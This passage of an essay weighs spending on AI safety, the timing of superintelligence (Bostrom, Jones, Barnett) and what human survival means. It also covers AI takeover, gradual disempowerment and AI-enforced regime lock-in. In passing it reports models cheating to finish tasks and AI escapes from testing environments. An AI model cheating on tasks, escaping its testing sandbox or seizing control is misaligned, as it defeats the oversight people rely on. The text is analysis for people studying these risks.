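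How much of the risk spending can remove matters as much as the size of the risk. In his simulations, Jones let that share range from none to all, which fairly reflects how little anyone knows. Money spent on making a superintelligence safe is wasted if it would be safe anyway or if nobody can make it safe. Even a 50% risk gives a government no reason to spend money on reducing it if nothing can change it.

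*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes models like Jones's for a different reason. They assume that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, and don't consider what incentives it would have to harm or help them. This criticism is reasonable, and the risk in every calculation above would be lower if there were a good argument that such a system would leave people alone. But that argument would have to be very convincing to bring a 5% risk close to zero.

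### When other ways of saving lives do more good

A policy can pass a cost-benefit test because it is worth its cost to Americans, yet not be the best way to save lives. Shulman and Thornley's package would save about five million people worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each, or $16,000 each with their preferred estimate of the cut in risk. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000. A donor who counts only present people, and counts them equally wherever they live, should therefore buy nets before paying for the whole package.

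Spending on AI risk might do better than spending on other extinction risks. Alexander estimated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of the world is worth about 7,000 present lives, which the best charities could save for $30 million. He thought the same money spent on preventing extinction could "probably do much better" than one in a million. But on Greaves and MacAskill's guess, it would cut the risk by only about 1 in 3.3 million, and so would save about a third as many present lives as the best charities would. They meant the guess as a minimum, but nobody has good evidence that the true figure is higher.

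Even if the first billion dollars spent on AI safety does better than bed nets, the tenth may not. Suppose the first billion cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000. The table compares three tests that a donor or government might apply to each further billion. In the steep case, each billion cuts the risk by half as much as the one before. In the slow case, the second billion cuts it by half as much as the first, the third by a third as much as the first, and so on.

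| Test for each extra $1 billion | Smallest cut in risk that passes | Billions that pass (steep) | Billions that pass (slow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves more present lives than malaria nets | 1 in 33,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Passes Shulman and Thornley's cautious cost-benefit test | 1 in 1.2 million | 7 | About 120 |
| Saves more lives than nets, counting 39 trillion future people | 1 in 160 million | 14 | About 16,000 |

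The figures are invented, but the order of the tests doesn't depend on them. A donor who cares only about present people would switch to nets quite early. An American official would continue longer, because the government values its citizens' lives at millions of dollars each and doesn't compare every policy with the cheapest way to save a life abroad. A strong longtermist would continue longest.

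The danger to people alive today is a good reason for governments to spend more on AI safety than they do. But someone who ranks AI safety above every other way to save lives will usually need to give future people some weight, or believe that spending on it is unusually effective.

Contractualism, a moral theory that compares individuals' claims without adding them up, gives another reason to favour nets. It supports the priority for people in grave danger discussed earlier. *If Contractualism, Then AMF* (the Against Malaria Foundation) concludes that the world's poorest people have a stronger claim on donors than anyone who would gain only a slightly lower risk of extinction. Someone who accepts this would fund nets even if AI safety saved more lives in total. But the argument is much weaker against a policy that would cut everyone's risk of death by one percentage point, since each person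 would then have a substantial claim.

### What voters would accept

Shulman and Thornley don't reject longtermism, but they think longtermists should ask governments to follow cost-benefit analysis because voters would accept it. A policy that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss could demand almost anything of people alive now. A government might pay researchers large salaries to stay out of risky fields, or build underground colonies where people live permanently cut off from everyone else. To pay for this, it might raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley argue that no democratic government could sustain such a policy, and that there would be clear moral objections to imposing it.

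They also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures would pass a cost-benefit test anyway and each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen starts to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of spread would cut the total risk by half a percentage point. If a monitoring system has already halved the chance that a spreading pathogen causes a catastrophe, the same research would cut the total by only a quarter of a point.

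The faster the returns fall, the closer the two policies come. In the table's steep case, a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would achieve 99% of the cut in risk that a strong longtermist would pay for, but in the slow case only about half. Shulman and Thornley expect a steep fall, but they offer no measurements. Even then, a strong longtermist might care about the remaining 1%. If humanity would otherwise last 300,000 years, that 1% would be worth about 60 million future lives, far more than the same money would save through nets.

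Ord, whom Shulman and Thornley cite as one such longtermist, disagreed that longtermism demands the sacrifices they describe. He replied, much as in the earlier comparison with foreigners, that someone who gives future people equal weight can still accept limits on what the present generation must give up, and stricter limits on what a government may force people to give up. Longtermists can also take account of what voters will support. Ord's own long-term target for protecting humanity from existential risk was perhaps 1% of the world's output. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost about 0.13% of American GDP a year, so Ord's target is several times larger as a share of output, but far below the sacrifices they describe.

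Shulman and Thornley reply that their objection applies only to the argument based on the enormous number of future people. They agree that other longtermist arguments don't demand too much, but say officials can't use those arguments to work out how much a policy must reduce the risk per billion dollars to deserve funding. Ord shows that longtermists need not demand extreme sacrifices, but a finance ministry still needs a figure for that threshold, and cost-benefit analysis supplies one.

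Shulman and Thornley even ask longtermists to commit to this standard in politics, and not to lobby privately for policies that go beyond it. Otherwise, voters may fear that longtermists with power would sacrifice present people, and may exclude longtermists from politics altogether.

Governments might not spend even as much as cost-benefit analysis supports. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger, but compares it with a similar one, asteroid impacts, which the United States has spent $3 billion to prevent, by a generous estimate. She guesses that this spending halved the risk of a devastating impact, which over ten years would lower each American's chance of dying in one by about 1 in 83,000. On these figures, the government paid about $0.75 million for each American life saved in expectation,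 a tenth of the $7.5 million benchmark she takes from Jones.

In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought that NASA should not try to protect the Earth from asteroids, so lack of public support doesn't explain the low figure. Chevalier suggests that people find it hard to judge how much a government should spend on a very unlikely event. That would be even harder with AI, because people disagree about the probability. She also points out that an asteroid defence protects every country, so each has a reason to let others pay. A country could also speed up its own AI development while others hold back.

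These are good explanations of why governments spend so little, but they don't show that spending more would be a mistake. Shulman and Thornley count only the benefits to Americans and assume that the United States pays the full cost, and their package still passes their test.

### What only concern for the far future would pay for

Some projects would do little for people alive today but could matter a lot for long-run survival. Shulman and Thornley's main example is a refuge, a large shelter with enough supplies and equipment for its occupants to survive a catastrophe and then rebuild civilisation. If a refuge holds 10,000 people and everyone else dies, it saves almost none of the present population, so it would look like a very poor way to save lives by ordinary standards. But humanity might survive because of it.

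Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges out of what people are willing to pay for their moral commitments. American agencies have occasionally counted this willingness to pay as a benefit. When the Department of Justice assessed rules on access to public buildings, for example, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to help those who do. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year to humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it, which Shulman and Thornley think would be enough for extensive refuges.

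Some evidence suggests that people could come to care about humanity's long-term survival. In one survey, only 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But answering a survey this way costs nothing, so this is weak evidence that anyone would pay even $5.

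Refuges would also be more useful against some dangers than others. A sealed shelter could keep out a pathogen or feed people through a nuclear winter, but it would be much less useful against a hostile superintelligence, which could search for survivors indefinitely. Some refuges would also help people alive today. If an island country stored enough food to survive a nuclear winter, everyone living there would benefit, so its government could justify part of the cost the way it justifies other public spending.

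Caring about the far future would also change how governments divide money between risks. Ord estimates that a full-scale nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening in a century but only a 0.1% chance of permanently destroying humanity's prospects. Preventing one is therefore an excellent way to save people alive today but a less effective way to protect the long future. With a fixed budget, a strong longtermist would probably move some money from nuclear war to AI and pandemics. The shift might be smaller if a nuclear war left survivors more vulnerable to other disasters.

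In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. His broader objection was that any agreement between longtermists and people concerned only with the present was fragile. If AI progress slowed and the near-term danger faded, people who had joined the effort only to save their own lives would have no reason to stay. He also warned that some people might decide that advanced AI would benefit them enough to justify a small risk of extinction, and so want companies to build it faster.

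## How the time horizon changes the advice on AI speed

Someone who counts only people alive today and someone who also counts people born over the next 300,000 years can agree that governments should spend more on AI safety, yet disagree sharply about delaying superintelligence. Safety research costs people alive today some income, but during a delay many of them could die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured.

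### What a year's delay would have to achieve

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a safe superintelligence would end nearly all deaths as soon as a company launched it, and that an unsafe one would kill everyone. Suppose also that every death counts equally, and that a delay affects only the number of deaths before launch and the risk of catastrophe. Launching a year later would then mean about 62 million more deaths, which is 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would save 82 million people in expectation. If only present people count, the delay is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

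Suppose that humanity will last 300,000 years if it avoids this catastrophe, and that each of those years matters equally. A year's delay then loses at most one year of life with a safe superintelligence, or one 300,000th of the total. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0003 percentage points is enough to make up for that. If only people alive today counted, the cut would have to be over 2,000 times larger.

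Shulman and Thornley assume that their package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If money alone achieves this, it saves about 8.2 million present people in expectation, and officials can support it whether they count only present people or the next 300,000 years. If the same cut requires delaying AI by a year, officials who count only present people should refuse, because the delay would lose 62 million lives. Officials who count the next 300,000 years should accept, because the cut saves an expected 300 years of humanity's future and the delay loses one.

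Nobody knows how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a year's delay helps people alive today when the initial risk is above about 7.5%, and helps the long-term future when it is above about 0.003%. For someone who accepts the median estimate of 5% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the case for a delay would therefore depend on the time horizon. If the risk is above 10%, as Hubinger believes, a delay would help both people alive today and the long-term future.

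Different assumptions would change these thresholds. If superintelligence gave each dying person only ten more years, while a catastrophe took 40 years from the average person, a year's delay would be justified for present people if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.19 percentage points. The long-run threshold rises if later centuries are also dangerous. At an extinction risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect only about 400 more years, and a year's delay has to cut the risk by about 0.25 points. The thresholds for the two horizons therefore differ most when the danger will soon pass.

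### Bostrom's two answers

Bostrom has done both calculations, 23 years apart. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over ten million years. A one-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk by just a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts only existing people and reaches very different results. Bostrom rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people already die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery. The surgery might kill the patient, but without it the disease will.

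His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is just over 30. Bostrom assumes that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and at that rate the average person would live another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when

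(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This condition holds for any risk below about 97%. If a successful launch would add only 20 years, the condition becomes (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit falls to about 33%. If life after the launch were twice as good, the two limits would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. But Bostrom had anticipated its argument in his 2003 paper, where he wrote that someone who cares only about existing people should put more emphasis on speed, because those people have to stay alive long enough to benefit. That person would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe that destroys the species.

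Bostrom's 2026 analysis leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work. He does not offer its results as his view of what is best all things considered, and he writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### How long to wait

The 97% limit applies to a choice between now and never, but people could also launch superintelligence later, when it is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch (1 in 40) and a 1-in-1,400 chance after a successful one. Safety research reduces the risk of a catastrophic launch by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the extra safety adds more to life expectancy than the deaths during the wait take away. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

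P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after the launch, and r is the rate of safety progress. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and P is about 19%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is then eight months. The table gives the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for several starting risks, with the results at a 3% discount rate in brackets where they differ.

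| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now (never) | Launch now (never) |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now (29 years) | 14 years (76 years) |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) | 13.8 years (15.8 years) |
| 50% | 6.8 months (7.5 months) | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years (same) |

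Without discounting, most of these delays are short. Further waiting soon becomes unnecessary when safety progress is rapid, and waiting doesn't help if there is no progress at all. The delays are long when the starting risk is high and progress is slow.

Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait much longer. Binder's *a simple model of agi deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk from launching AGI against the risk that something else wipes out humanity first. If safety research removes 10% of the remaining launch risk each year and other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, it is best to launch once the launch risk has fallen to about 1%. Starting from 20%, that takes about 29 years instead of eight months. Binder adds that most people who might make the decision probably care more about their own survival, or that of their descendants and ideals, than about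 humanity's.

Bostrom's model also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant 2.5% annual risk of death, which gives people an average of 40 more years but implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the population. With that death rate, under the same formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6% instead of 19%, and the wait from a 20% risk grows from eight months to about eleven years. The true wait would be somewhat shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but much of the apparent case for haste comes from assuming a constant 2.5% risk.

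In the more detailed versions of his model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. It then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year, before slowing further. In one scenario, companies are five years from such a system, the risk starts at 20%, and safety work removes 5% of it each year until the system is ready. The best plan is then to pause for about nine months before releasing the system. If companies could also control how fast they built it, the best plan would be to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years before release.

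Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would probably learn more from the finished system than from its predecessors, so a late pause makes sense at either time horizon. But the rates are assumptions, and someone who counts later generations would lose much less by keeping the five years of preparation as well as the pause.

Progress against ageing would reduce what existing people lose by waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people learning that, even without superintelligence, age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Existing people would then lose less by waiting 50 years than they would now by waiting ten. Research on ageing could therefore bring the advice for the two horizons closer together.

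### Discounting and priority to the worse off

Discounting strengthens the case for caution in Bostrom's basic model, because it reduces the value of the centuries of extra life that a launch might bring. It has the opposite effect in arguments about future generations, where it reduces the value of later lives. With a 3% discount rate, the highest risk at which the model favors launching now over never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. Discounting can instead weaken the case for caution in the model if life after the launch would be much better, because impatient people want that better life sooner.

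Bostrom also considers whether extra years become less valuable as people have more of them. Few people would toss a coin if heads doubled the rest of their life and tails killed them immediately. Allowing for this lengthens the best delays, but usually not by much.

Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that this is a reason to launch superintelligence sooner. The old and the sick may die during a delay, and people who are poor or miserable have less to lose from a catastrophe and more to gain from a success. Someone could reply that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life, so extra years matter much more to the young, which would favour a longer delay. Bostrom answers that the main reason old people value extra life less is that old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites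 a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

Bostrom decides who is worse off by looking at how people would fare without superintelligence. But if a launch goes wrong, children will have the shortest lives, and some will die before they are five. Someone who gives priority to those who fare worst could therefore think preventing this outcome matters most, and prefer to wait.

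### Trading extinction risk for growth

Before his work on safety spending, Jones asked in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year people use it. Americans value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption, so the risk is as bad for them as losing 6% of their consumption, which is less than they gain from the growth.

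As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to their consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss from the risk then equals the gain from the AI. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is equivalent to 12% of their consumption from the start, which is more than they gain, so they should never use it.

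How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as they get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much well-being as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

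Jones then considers a one-off risk and the possibility that AI lengthens lives. If each doubling of consumption again adds half as much well-being as the last, 10% growth alone justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would justify only about 7%, because consumption can add only so much well-being. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises to 29%. Jones's highest limits, like Bostrom's results, depend mostly on the assumption that AI would greatly extend life.

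Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk in this model. When Jones reduces the discount rate in the case of infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because more of the future is at stake. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. Part of this increase comes from the population growing faster forever, but in Jones's simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

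Jones compares using AI now with never using it, so this result does not show that longtermists should gamble on AI. Someone with a 300,000-year horizon would lose only a 3,000th of the benefit by waiting a century, so they would wait even if it lowered the risk by only 0.05 percentage points. Jones notes that delay may be the best choice while the risk can still fall. In a forum post, *'The AI Dilemma'*, Houlden (2024) added pauses and safety progress to Jones's model. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that a pause was best in some cases.

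### The patient's wishes

Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would bring very long lives to everyone. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. If the launch added only 20 years to each life, his timing formula would recommend waiting nearly eleven years instead of eight months. Life-extending treatments might also reach only the rich. Slow clinical trials would matter less than they seem to, because delaying the launch by a year would still delay the treatments by a year.

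The comparison with surgery is also weak because a patient chooses to risk only their own life, while a company that launches superintelligence puts everyone at risk, including people who would refuse. Häggström argues that a company should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Although people who die during a delay haven't consented to it either, most people think it is worse to expose someone to a deadly risk than to fail to rescue them. An early launch would also expose the young to a danger that many of them could avoid by waiting.

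The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse. Bostrom's first model implies that a launch certain to kill 97% of people would be worthwhile if the other 3% could expect to live 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that, so average life expectancy cannot be the only thing that matters, even to someone who ignores future generations.

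People also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom considers concern for relatives and thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents might want a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people might want an earlier launch to save their parents. However, he counts only relatives who are already alive. Häggström objects that his own concern for future generations falls outside the analysis. Many people want their children to have children, or want the world to go on after they die. These are wishes of existing people, and a catastrophe would frustrate them.

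Including them would change the advice, but less than longtermists might hope. In the illustration, if everyone valued humanity's survival as much as their own life, a catastrophe would be twice as bad for them, and a cut of about 0.38 points would justify a year's delay. They would have to value humanity's survival over 2,000 times as much as their own life for a cut of 0.0003 points to justify the same delay.

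Häggström suspects that the average person would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He may be right, but he cites no survey. He also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The accusation is only partly fair, since Bostrom says in both his abstract and his conclusion that he considers only existing people. But a policymaker could easily remember the surgery comparison and forget that restriction.

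Häggström particularly feared that the paper would encourage Dario Amodei to press ahead. In September 2026 Amodei instead called for a slower pace.

### A case for acceleration

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) favours speeding up AI. He expects it to bring medical advances and prosperity to billions of people alive today, and thinks we can reliably predict only short-term effects. He points out that nobody would accept a catastrophic war because a calculation showed it would bring benefits over the next billion years.

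Barnett would delay AI by a year to cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not by ten years to cut it by one point. Both choices fit the illustration if only people alive today count, because a ten-year delay would then have to cut the risk by about 7.5 points. On a 300,000-year horizon, a cut of 0.003 points would be enough to justify the ten-year delay, so a one-point cut would justify it many times over. Barnett says nearly a billion people would die during those ten years. At the current rate, the number would be about 620 million, which is still far more than the 82 million that a one-point cut would save.

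He also argues that Bostrom's 2003 calculation doesn't apply to AI, because AI systems that killed humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own. He calls this a "replacement" catastrophe and considers it a disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but not the loss of the enormous future Bostrom had in mind.

Several people disagreed in the comments on Barnett's post. Toby Tremlett pointed out that people could use AI to make a pathogen that killed everyone before AI systems could survive alone. Once the power stations failed, there would be no AI left to replace humanity. Denkenberger argued that even a takeover would have enormous long-term effects unless an AI civilisation were worth almost exactly as much as a human one.

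Barnett replied that preventing a takeover now might only postpone the loss of human control. Denkenberger thought eventual loss was likely but not certain, and that even a small chance of avoiding it mattered. Over 300,000 years, a 1% chance of keeping control throughout gives an expected 3,000 years of human control. This is a strong reply if human control would make the future much better, but Barnett doubts it would.

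The commenter Charlie Guthmann objected that Barnett could not call AI's harms unpredictable and then take its benefits for granted. He noted that new drugs take at least about seven years to be approved, and that better medical knowledge doesn't make people stop smoking. Barnett could answer that medical benefits in the next few decades are easier to foresee than anything in the distant future. But extinction in the next few decades would also be a near-term effect, and its main long-term consequence, that there would be no more people, is easy to predict.

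Barnett's most important claims are that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would do little to reduce the risk. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, discovered problems and fixed them. This is a sensible approach to failures that leave people alive to learn from them, but it can't correct one that kills everyone. The commenter titotal added that people find it harder to adapt to a technology when it changes very quickly, which is a reason not to accelerate it. Barnett wrote in January 2026 that he saw no evidence that AI systems were only pretending to share human goals. The escapes from testing environments that summer don't show such deception, but they make it harder to rely on good behaviour in ordinary conversations.

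If Barnett is right that delay would not reduce the risk, then delay fails the test at either horizon, since even the long-run test requires some reduction in risk. A pause could also make AI more dangerous. Bostrom warns that it might move development to less careful countries or secret military programmes, or let computing power build up so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A pause might also become permanent, which would deprive humanity of a technology that could protect it from other dangers.

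These possibilities should worry longtermists at least as much as anyone else. On a 300,000-year horizon, the years lost to a pause hardly matter, but a badly designed pause that raised the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be equivalent to losing 300 years. Longtermists therefore have equally strong reasons to support a pause that makes AI safer and to oppose one that makes it more dangerous.

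## Which AI outcomes matter most on a long horizon

Barnett's "replacement" catastrophe, in which AI kills everyone and then builds its own civilisation, would end humanity as most people understand the word. Some longtermists think much of what they want to protect could survive it. So anyone who wants humanity to last another 300,000 years has to decide what would count as survival.

### What has to continue

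The simplest definition of humanity is the biological species, which survives as long as some human beings are alive, however few they are and whoever rules them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) does not settle a hard case for this definition, in which no biological humans remain but digital copies of human minds keep working. Under this definition, humanity is extinct in that case, even if the copies remember their childhoods and think of themselves as human.

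Another answer is civilisation, meaning knowledge, institutions and people's ability to govern themselves. Ten thousand survivors who could no longer read would not continue it, though the digital copies might.

Many people also want certain values to last. *How To Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory* (2018) quotes the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who wrote that people don't care only about "humanity's bare survival" but also want future generations to flourish. This seems right, but making the values of 2026 a condition of survival is risky, because people in 1726 would have wanted to preserve some values that almost everyone now rejects.

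The broadest definition of humanity includes any intelligent successor. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, quotes Ord's note that "humanity", in his definition of existential catastrophe, should include any new kinds of moral agents that people create. Human extinction might not be an existential catastrophe under that definition if the right successors took over.

Three possible outcomes show how much depends on the answer. In one, AI makes every important decision forever, while people stay numerous and comfortable. In another, a human dictator rules the world with the help of loyal AI systems, and the regime never ends. In the third, AI kills everyone and then builds a civilisation of conscious, happy AI systems.

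| What has to continue | Humans powerless under AI | Lasting human dictatorship | Extinction, then flourishing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The species | Continues | Continues | Ends |
| Civilisation | Continues, but people no longer direct it | Continues under one ruler | Continues only if the AI civilisation counts as ours |
| Human values | Continue if the AI shares them | Only the dictator's are sure to continue | Continue if the AI shares them |
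| Any intelligent successor | Continues | Continues | Continues |

### Three rankings

Someone who counts only present people would consider extinction the worst outcome, because it kills all 8.2 billion of them. Comfortable powerlessness would probably be the least bad, since a dictator is more likely to imprison or kill people. Dictatorship would be worse than extinction if the dictator made most lives worse than death.

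Someone who cares about the species would also put extinction last, but might see little difference between rule by a human dictator and rule by an AI. They would care about which ruler is more likely to keep humans alive for 300,000 years. A human dictator would probably want human subjects, whereas an AI might lose interest in them.

A longtermist who accepts the total view, which ranks outcomes by total well-being, could reverse the order. Suppose 39 trillion people live good lives in the comfortable world, the same number have lives a tenth as good under the dictator, and the AI civilisation contains 390 trillion lives as good as those in the comfortable world. Extinction followed by flourishing AI then has ten times as much well-being as comfortable powerlessness and a hundred times as much as dictatorship, and the 8.2 billion deaths hardly affect the total.

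This ranking assumes that the AI systems flourish only if humanity dies out. If the same 390 trillion AI lives could exist alongside comfortable humans, the total would be 429 trillion, and even the total view would favour keeping people alive.

It also assumes that the successors would flourish. Carlsmith points out that someone who is optimistic about the future misaligned AI would create should see less harm in human disempowerment. But he doubts that intelligence alone would give an AI good goals. If people programmed an AI to lose at chess, it would not learn that it ought to win, or to reduce poverty, just by becoming more intelligent. An AI that killed everyone might fill the world with machines that feel nothing. If the successors had a 5% chance of flourishing and the future were otherwise worthless, extinction would be worth 19.5 trillion good lives in expectation, half as much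 as the comfortable world. In this example, the total view favours extinction only if that chance is above 10%.

### Losing control without dying out

People could lose control of their future without any AI attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how this might happen. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. They use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion in favour of more replacement, which makes them richer still. Governments that no longer depend on people's labour have less reason to serve them, and AI gives those governments more influence over what people believe.

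Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not prevent this, because it could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, cites a similar forecast by Krook, who expects a "slow and irrevocable decline" in human autonomy.

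A slow decline gives people many chances to change course, so it is hard to show that it would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must have no realistic way to regain it. A country that lets AI write its budgets meets neither condition if voters can still end the arrangement. It could meet both if the army, the courts and the vote count also ran on AI that voters could no longer control.

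Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, because keeping people well requires a large share of the world's resources. MacAskill disagrees. In comments on Hutchinson's post about longtermists' priorities, he estimated that if AI disempowers humanity, the species has a more than 50% chance of surviving beyond 2100, and perhaps 80% or more. Present civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so humanity might survive if even a few AI systems had a slight wish to keep some humans, whether from nostalgia, a past promise or scientific curiosity.

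This argument is good for a mature AI civilisation but weaker for its first decades. Humans need the Earth's air, water and farmland, and AI would start building on Earth. Machines could make the planet uninhabitable while most of the solar system was still untouched. Another commenter, Tristan Katz, found the arguments that disempowerment would most likely end in extinction quite compelling.

### From extinction to concentrated power

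The disagreement about what must continue helps explain why many longtermists now talk less about extinction. Hutchinson described this shift towards dangers such as extreme concentration of power among humans, and found it confusing because extinction is so clearly permanent.

Hutchinson found several reasons for the change. Ten years ago it seemed possible that AI would never understand human goals. Today's models can usually work out what someone wants from a short, vague request, and when they misbehave, the reason is often easy to recognise, as when they cheat to finish a task. If AI became superintelligent within days, nobody would have time to plan how to seize it, and if it took many decades, governments could adapt. At the present pace, ambitious people may have time to make plans before governments can stop them. She also thought the American federal government had become less respectful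 of the separation of powers and unusually hostile to AI safety laws.

Hutchinson doubted that these reasons fully justified the shift. Turmoil on OpenAI's board had made AI companies' ambitions more vivid, even to people who should already have expected them. Longtermists who want allies also have an incentive to emphasise concentrated power, because it worries many people who find extinction far-fetched. She ended up giving non-extinction risks somewhat more priority than before, but was nervous that she was just following the mood around her.

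In reply, MacAskill estimated a below 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and an above 50% chance that an event by then will meaningfully affect the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation. He said the second figure would be lower if it counted only events with predictable effects, but not by enough to change his conclusion.

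In the first estimate, MacAskill counts AI as Earth-originating life and expects it to spread through space after almost any takeover, so the estimate is not a forecast of human extinction. His figure would still be below 1% if he thought AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone. Someone who wants human beings to survive can therefore accept the estimate and still regard human extinction as the main danger. The other estimate covers only how likely a lasting change is, not how large it would be or whether anyone could improve it.

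MacAskill also mentioned a survey he ran at a meeting on existential security in February 2026, in which respondents ranked areas where a highly capable person could work. They put AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risks fifth. But only 16 people answered, and MacAskill warned that they were probably not typical even of attendees.

His point about neglect is a better reason to change priorities. He estimated that the effective altruism and AI safety communities devote 10 to 100 times as much money and labour to AI safety as to preventing extreme concentration of human power. A longtermist could therefore think an AI takeover is the larger danger and still assign the next researcher to preventing coups.

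Hutchinson notes that some measures help with both dangers. A pause would give society more time to prepare, and protection for whistleblowers could expose either a dangerous model or an executive's plan to seize power. But defences against engineered pathogens mainly reduce the risk of extinction. Other measures could reduce one danger while increasing the other. For example, the first country to build superintelligence might end a dangerous race by using it to shut down every rival project. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that this could also make "snap coups" possible, because whoever controlled the system could overthrow any political or military authority, including that country's own government.

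### How AI could make a regime last

Dictators have always depended on soldiers, who can refuse to fire, and officials, who can resign, and every ruler eventually dies. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that a regime would find it much easier to guarantee the loyalty of AI supporters than of human ones, and that AI could let countries make commitments that nobody could revoke.

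Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained how this could preserve a set of rules indefinitely in *AGI and Lock-in*, whose argument MacAskill summarises in his Forethought essay on lasting change. Suppose one power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives that AI control of the police and the military, or builds police and military AI systems that obey the constitution and stop anyone from building rivals.
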